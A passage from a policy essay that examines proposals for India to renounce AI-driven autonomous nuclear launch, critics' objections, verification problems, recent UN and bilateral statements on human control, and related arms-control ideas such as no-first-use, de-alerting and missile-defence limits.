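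China has publicly demonstrated much less than that. In 2022 it equipped its Jilin-1 observation satellite with AI that reportedly identified small objects with 95 per cent precision, and another AI-equipped satellite tracked an American aircraft carrier. A carrier is a huge ship on the surface, so tracking one is little evidence that China can find a submerged submarine. Chinese companies are also developing underwater drones, and Saalman cites one with sonar that could be used to detect submarines in a crisis.

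Precision is the share of the software's identifications that are correct. It does not measure how many objects the software misses. An attacker who wants to disarm a country has to find nearly every launcher at once. Suppose the attacker had a 95 per cent chance of finding each of 50 launchers, and each search succeeded or failed independently. It would find all 50 only about 8 per cent of the time (0.95 to the power of 50), and would miss two or three launchers on average. In practice the searches would not be independent, because one flaw in India's camouflage could expose many launchers and one good type of decoy could fool the software repeatedly.

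This fits Menon's view that rivals can contest any technology. The Tsinghua authors themselves proposed deceiving the enemy's AI or attacking its sensors. But an attack on sensors during a crisis could look like the start of a larger strike, and two or three surviving launchers might not reassure a government. The Future of Life Institute's *Responsible AI in Nuclear Domain* (2025) reports experts' concern that nuclear powers will be tempted to target each other's nuclear forces and command, which creates "great time pressure to launch".

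Menon warns India against expanding its nuclear arsenal to make it more survivable. Better tracking would make that advice harder to follow. If a force of 200 launchers lost the same 95 per cent, ten would remain, so building more launchers may look easier than hiding them better.

From public sources, India's own use of AI in nuclear-related systems seems more modest. Saalman reports that the director of India's missile laboratory said in February 2025 that it uses AI to streamline production of missiles, including the nuclear-capable Agni and Prithvi. India's Rafale fighters, which can carry nuclear weapons, have an AI system that processes aerial images up to 100 times faster than earlier models. The navy is thought to be adding AI to the software that monitors propulsion, power and damage on its next warships, including nuclear vessels. These uses are far from launch decisions, though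 faster image processing could help with targeting. The government discloses little else, and a 2022 defence ministry report on military AI does not contain the word "nuclear".

Even less is public about Pakistan, which Saalman's survey does not cover. *Impact of AI on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (Topychkanov 2020) brought together Indian and Pakistani experts but is too old to show what Pakistan has now. Pakistan could benefit from AI without building its own systems. Sushant Singh says China gave Pakistan real-time intelligence in May 2025. If so, China could also share satellite images that Chinese AI had analysed.

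### A human decision based on a machine's warning

Menon gives a rule only for launch, in the declaration that the Indian strategist Bharat Karnad attacked within days. Menon does not rule out AI in warning, advice or targeting. A government could therefore keep to the declaration and still start a nuclear war because of a machine's mistake, as in the false alarm above, where a human gives the order.

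Part of the risk is automation bias, the psychological tendency to trust a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. This bias is likely to be worst when the machine has usually been right and there is little time to check.

Lieutenant General Vipul Shinghal, a deputy chief of India's army, wants AI to assist and recommend under "institutionalised human control", according to Rediff's *AI in Defence*. In RNA Media's *Commanders Must Be Technocrats* (2026), he adds that commanders must understand what data a system uses and whether its analysis could be flawed or manipulated. He was talking about the armed forces in general. An army commander can learn this over months, but a prime minister has no time to do so after a missile warning.

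A 2025 brief from Menon's own Takshashila Institution deals with the gap more directly, although nothing indicates that he worked on it. *A Proposed Stance for India on LAWS* (lethal autonomous weapons systems) objects to definitions that exempt a weapon as long as a human gives the final approval. It warns of an "autonomy cascade", in which militaries automate one task after another until people are no longer involved where oversight is needed. The brief rates fully autonomous nuclear weapons an unacceptable risk and semi-autonomous ones a high risk. For high-risk systems, it recommends that humans control the whole process, from identifying the target to the strike.

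The American policy that Menon cites as a precedent is also broader than his proposal. In the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which Saalman quotes, the US promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. "Informing" would cover warnings and advice, which Menon's wording leaves out. Even the broader policy would not prevent automation bias, since the human might just pass on what the software reported.

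If India keeps to its posture of waiting for a nuclear explosion before it retaliates, its leaders need not rely on a machine to tell them that an attack has happened. They would still have to know who was responsible, and in a war on two fronts it could be either Pakistan or China. If radars and ground stations were damaged, they might depend on software to reconstruct a missile's path. A mistake could lead India to retaliate against the wrong country, although leaders who expected their command system to survive could take hours to check.

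## The restraints Menon proposes, and the case against them

Menon wants India to declare that it will not use AI for "autonomously launching nuclear weapons". His only argument for this in the column is that the United States has already made such an announcement. He adds that the subject could be "another realm for India-USA cooperation".

He does not identify the announcement, but it was most likely the Biden administration's promise to keep a human in the loop, made in the Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022. He may also have been thinking of the State Department's declaration on military AI, issued in February 2023, three months before his column. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, notes that in the original draft the department asked governments to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions, but the final version does not mention nuclear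 weapons.

The precedent is weaker now. The Trump administration decided to skip its own Nuclear Posture Review, according to RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, so it is unclear whether the 2022 promise still stands. Still, the head of US Strategic Command told the Senate in March 2025 that AI would remain subordinate to human authority, though he also planned to use it to speed up decisions.

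Menon does not say what India and the United States would do together. They could easily write a joint statement, but it would not commit Pakistan or China, the countries whose machines could endanger India. India does not fear an American launch.

The declaration would also deny India one way to ensure retaliation. A country that will only retaliate has one good reason to want autonomous launch, which is that a first strike might kill everyone with the authority to order a reply. An autonomous system would make the reply certain, but it might also mistake a communications failure for the destruction of Delhi and attack a country that had done nothing. Menon's extra command posts are meant to solve the same problem while leaving the decision with people.

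### Karnad's attack

Bharat Karnad served on the board that drafted India's first nuclear doctrine and has long argued for a much larger arsenal. He called Menon's proposal "foolish and dangerous" in *A lot of Twaddle about AI and nuclear weapons, tacnukes*, a post that appeared within days of the proposal's publication on 16 May 2023. Much of the post is abuse, but it also contains a serious argument.

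Karnad first argues that AI is too new for anyone to know how useful it will be to a nuclear force. China and the United States lead the field, and he thinks even they have been careful not to judge it too early. If India gives up a use of AI now, it may learn how valuable that use is only when a rival has it.

He also thinks India would lose bargaining power by accepting limits before it has a working system. A country that has one can trade limits on it for limits on another country's, but India is "still at the starting block" and would get nothing in return. He sees the same habit of giving up leverage in the 2008 civil nuclear agreement with the United States, under which India put some of its reactors under international safeguards, leaving it less material for weapons.

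His third argument is historical. Jawaharlal Nehru campaigned against nuclear testing in the 1950s, and India signed the 1963 treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere and under water. After that, India could test only underground, which was much more expensive. India had a plutonium plant by 1964 but, unlike China, did not test a weapon in time for the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty to recognise it as a nuclear power. In 1998 Atal Bihari Vajpayee announced a moratorium on testing, despite what Karnad says were warnings from officials that India's hydrogen bomb had failed. Indian nuclear scientists have disputed that it failed, but India has not tested one since.

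But Karnad misreads the column. He writes that Menon wants AI to play no part in India's nuclear forces, when Menon asks India to renounce only autonomous launch and supports using AI elsewhere in the arsenal. India could sign Menon's declaration and still develop AI for almost everything else, so the argument about AI's youth is much weaker. Karnad also spends several paragraphs refuting a claim Menon does not make, that India would set a moral example to the world.

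The history is a poor guide here too. India's restraint in the 1960s put it at a disadvantage because a treaty fixed the list of recognised nuclear powers and India could not be added later. AI has no such deadline, and a future government could withdraw the declaration.

The point about bargaining is harder to answer. Menon asks for nothing in exchange, though he wrote in his 2022 paper that "unilateral policy changes by national leaders" cannot stop the forces driving the nuclear competition. Giving up autonomous launch may not gain India much in a negotiation, since its rivals have no particular reason to think India wants it. But India could still have offered to make the promise if Pakistan did the same.

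Shanahan, a retired American general who once ran the Pentagon's AI centre, was not writing about Menon, but his criticism fits the column better than Karnad's does. He considers automated launch authority a well-understood danger that is "relatively easy to proscribe". He worries more about AI in ordinary intelligence and weapons systems, whose errors could affect a nuclear decision without the leader knowing that AI was involved. He would have officials disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. Disclosure would take more work than a declaration, but it would cover cases that Menon's wording misses.

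### A promise nobody can check

Another objection is that other countries could not verify the pledge. Satellite photographs can reveal a missile silo but not whether its launch system waits for a human, which might depend on a single software setting. Foreign inspectors could check that setting only if India let them into the network that carries its launch orders, and an engineer could change the setting after they left. In its 2025 brief on autonomous weapons, the Takshashila Institution describes methods for verifying AI agreements as untested and difficult to carry out. AI also has so many civilian uses that outsiders would struggle to monitor its development.

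Nobody can verify a no-first-use pledge either, but outsiders have some evidence to go on. If a country stores its warheads away from its missiles, it is not preparing to fire them in the next few minutes. Outsiders have no comparable evidence about launch software.

Governments seem to have little to gain by cheating on a pledge, which weakens this objection. Few leaders want to hand their most important decision to a machine, and a secret automatic system cannot deter anyone. This argument is not conclusive, because the Soviet Union built a partly automated retaliation system, Perimeter, and kept it secret for years. But an unverified pledge could still be useful inside India, where an official could cite it to turn down a proposal from a weapons laboratory.

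The Takshashila brief proposes a broader ban than Menon does. It would keep lethal autonomous weapons, which it defines as systems that can select targets and use lethal force without human oversight, out of every country's nuclear forces because of the consequences of losing control of them. The ban would cover a nuclear-armed underwater drone that a person launched but that then chose its own target. Menon's rule might allow such a drone because a human launched it.

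Takshashila proposes that India build support for these principles first and push for a binding treaty later. That will take time. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that UN talks on autonomous weapons ended in November 2026 with a weak agreement that left open whether any future rules would be binding. The United States and Russia were among the countries opposing anything stronger.

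### What governments have promised since

China made a promise similar to the one Menon proposes, and did so before India. In Lima on 16 November 2024, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear ...". As RSIS points out, this political statement had no legal force and covered only the decision to use the weapons. China and the United States have both been exploring AI in the rest of their nuclear command systems, and neither mentioned the subject in the national AI plans they published in 2025.

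A year later, in Resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the UN General Assembly demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems as a whole. It also urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies under which AI would not "autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons", and to explain voluntarily how they put those policies into practice. The resolution does not bind states.

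The Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. No nuclear-armed state voted in favour. India, Pakistan and China abstained, according to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus*. The United Nations lists the nine opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States.

The vote does not reliably show which governments would let a machine launch nuclear weapons. Britain and France voted against the resolution even though it mentions their policy of human control, which is broader than the Biden–Xi statement.

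India (2025) explained its abstention in the Assembly's disarmament committee in November. It said that "decisions to use nuclear weapons would be taken by humans" and that AI in nuclear command raised questions. But it also said that countries did not yet agree on what the concepts meant, that AI might improve nuclear command, and that nobody should stigmatise a whole technology. Menon's views are similar, since he also wants to forbid one use of AI and keep the others.

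In *Human Control and India's Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI*, Ballawar (2026), who used to work with India's foreign ministry, instead thinks India objected because the resolution did not fully account for the security of nuclear states outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. That would fit India's usual diplomacy, but India did not give it as a reason.

India repeated its position at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva on 24 February 2026, saying it had "clarified" that humans would take the decision (India, 2026). India has therefore publicly said most of what Menon asked for, though the differences in wording matter.

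| Statement | Date | What humans must control |
|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review | October 2022 | Actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision |
| Menon's proposal | May 2023 | The launch |
| Biden and Xi | November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| Resolution 80/23 | December 2025 | Command, control and communications systems |
| India | November 2025 and February 2026 | The decision to use nuclear weapons |

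A prime minister could decide in peacetime that a machine should retaliate if Delhi were destroyed and nobody could be reached. India could then say it had kept its word because a human had made the decision, even though a machine would carry out the launch by itself. Menon's wording rules this out. Nothing suggests that India plans such a system, but his wording is stricter than the official version, and India would give up nothing by adopting it if it has no such plans.

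Countries without nuclear weapons continue to press for human control over them. The 75 countries in the treaty that bans nuclear weapons called for this on 4 December 2026, at a meeting the nuclear powers did not attend, according to Periódico Zócalo's *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares* (2026).

### Keeping weapons off alert

Menon's 2022 paper is far more ambitious than the column, and its proposals depend on one another. Public pressure would make leaders accept mutual vulnerability, in which each side can destroy the other in retaliation, so neither gains by striking first. Leaders could then limit missile defences, sign a global no-first-use treaty and take their weapons off high alert.

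Of the proposed restraints, lower alert would reduce accidents most directly, because people would have hours to discover a false alarm while crews fetched the warheads. India already supports this officially. In its Geneva statement, India said that hair-trigger alert carries "unacceptable risks of unintentional or accidental use" and called for urgent steps to end it.

Low alert makes peacetime safer, but it leaves leaders with the dangerous step of readying warheads during a crisis. If both sides have stored their warheads, each may want to get them ready first. Menon proposes stopping conflicts before they reach that point, but he doubts governments can reliably do so.

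Submarines, Menon's first choice for India's deterrent, are a further problem because they have to carry their warheads to sea. India can require codes or several officers' consent before a launch, but it can't store the warheads apart from the missiles on a submarine at sea. China is moving toward higher alert for reasons that have little to do with India, and an Indian offer to lower alert would not remove the American threat that concerns Chinese planners.

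### Promising not to strike first

Menon sees a global no-first-use treaty as the way to lower alert levels. Launch on warning makes sense only for a government that expects another to strike first. If every nuclear power had credibly promised not to strike first, each could wait for proof of an attack.

Nitin Pai, a co-founder of the Takshashila Institution, had made a related case in *No first use, for us and for all*. He argued that once India could retaliate from land, air and sea, it should turn its diplomacy towards a world in which nobody uses nuclear weapons. Pai thus treats India's submarines as helping to make the policy possible. Menon lists submarine-launched missiles as one of two obstacles to the treaty, but does not explain how to overcome that obstacle.

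His other obstacle is extended deterrence, a nuclear power's promise to defend its allies with its own arsenal. Japan, South Korea and most of NATO rely on such a promise from the United States, which has never ruled out using nuclear weapons first if an ally faces defeat in a conventional war. Under Menon's treaty, the promise would cover only nuclear attacks. He says the allies must accept that no other power will risk "its own nuclear destruction to help them".

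But if that is true, it also undermines the protection his proposal would leave US allies. An American president who would not risk Washington for Seoul before a nuclear strike on Seoul might not risk it afterwards either. Allies who came to believe this could build their own bombs, and Menon concedes that extended deterrence may have limited proliferation.

China looks like an easier signatory, because it already has a no-first-use policy. But it does not recognise India as a nuclear-armed power, and it might refuse to sign a treaty that listed India as one. Separate declarations with identical wording could avoid the question of status. They would not make the pledge more acceptable to Pakistan, which would still be giving up the threat of first use, its main means of countering India's larger army.

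Menon's treaty would also make an exception by letting a country keep the option of a nuclear reply to a chemical or biological attack whose effects it found unacceptable, much as India does now. A government could then use nuclear weapons first without breaking the treaty, and might do so after blaming the wrong country for an outbreak of disease.

Even a treaty without exceptions would depend on trust. In October 2025, India told Pakistan at the UN that it "will not use its nuclear weapons first" (India, 2025). Karnad writes that Shivshankar Menon, a former national security adviser, has described situations in which India might strike first. A Pakistani planner who has heard both statements will probably prepare for an Indian first strike.

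### Two defended sites

Menon thinks limits on missile defence have to come before the no-first-use treaty. He would revive the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, which the United States left in 2002, and extend it to all nuclear powers. Each could defend two sites of its choice. The original treaty also allowed two, but a 1974 protocol cut the number to one.

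A missile shield can make accidents more likely because it works best against a force that has already taken losses. Pakistan has about 170 warheads. If it fired all of them at a shield that stopped 80 per cent, 34 would get through. If India had first destroyed nine-tenths of the warheads on the ground, only three or four would get through. India has promised not to strike first with nuclear weapons, but Pakistani planners need not believe that, and conventional missiles can destroy launchers too. Pakistan's obvious responses are to build more warheads or to keep its existing ones readier to fire, which could raise the risk of an accidental launch.

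India is nevertheless planning a much larger shield. In August 2025, three months after the conflict with Pakistan, Narendra Modi announced Mission Sudarshan Chakra, meant to protect strategic and civilian sites across the country by 2035. Under Menon's rule, India could defend Delhi and one other site, and a prime minister would have to tell people in Mumbai that the government had chosen to leave their city open to attack. India also has a strong case for defending its air bases and cities against drones and conventional missiles. Menon wants the treaty to cover cruise missiles and hypersonic gliders, but does not make clear whether he would limit the weapons or the defences against them. If he means the defences, India would have to give up protection it could need in any war with Pakistan, nuclear or not.

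Menon doubts that such shields work, so a critic might ask why anyone should negotiate limits on them. The best answer is that rivals plan for what a shield might do. Pakistan would probably start building missiles to overwhelm Sudarshan Chakra long before anyone knew how well it worked.

### Who would make leaders agree

Menon does not expect governments to do any of this on their own. He wants scientists, strategists, diplomats and soldiers to tell the public what a nuclear war would do to the climate and how one could start by accident, until leaders everywhere feel they must act. He would run the campaign as "information warfare" and base it outside the United Nations at first, because the nuclear powers have too much influence in the UN. The Federation of American Scientists, a Washington research group, could be its core. His model is the response to climate change, where public concern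 has pushed governments at least to promise cuts in emissions.

A campaign might influence an Indian or American election, but voters could not remove the Chinese Communist Party or the Pakistani army from power. Menon writes in the same paper that digital surveillance has strengthened authoritarian governments. India might therefore face more pressure to disarm than China or Pakistan. Indian voters have also tended to demand retaliation after terrorist attacks, which is when Menon most needs them to ask for restraint.

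Menon recognises the deeper problem that arms control "is possible when one does not require it". Countries that might fight cannot sign treaties as easily as those that trust each other. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 with nothing to replace it, which supports his point.

Still, the rule has exceptions. Washington and Moscow signed the 1972 treaty while they were backing opposite sides in Vietnam. India and Pakistan agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and they exchange lists of these sites each January. Biden and Xi made their statement when relations between their countries were poor. Hostile governments seem able to agree when they fear the same accident and have to give up little. A joint India–Pakistan statement that no machine will launch their nuclear weapons would meet both conditions,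 since neither country would have to dismantle or move anything.
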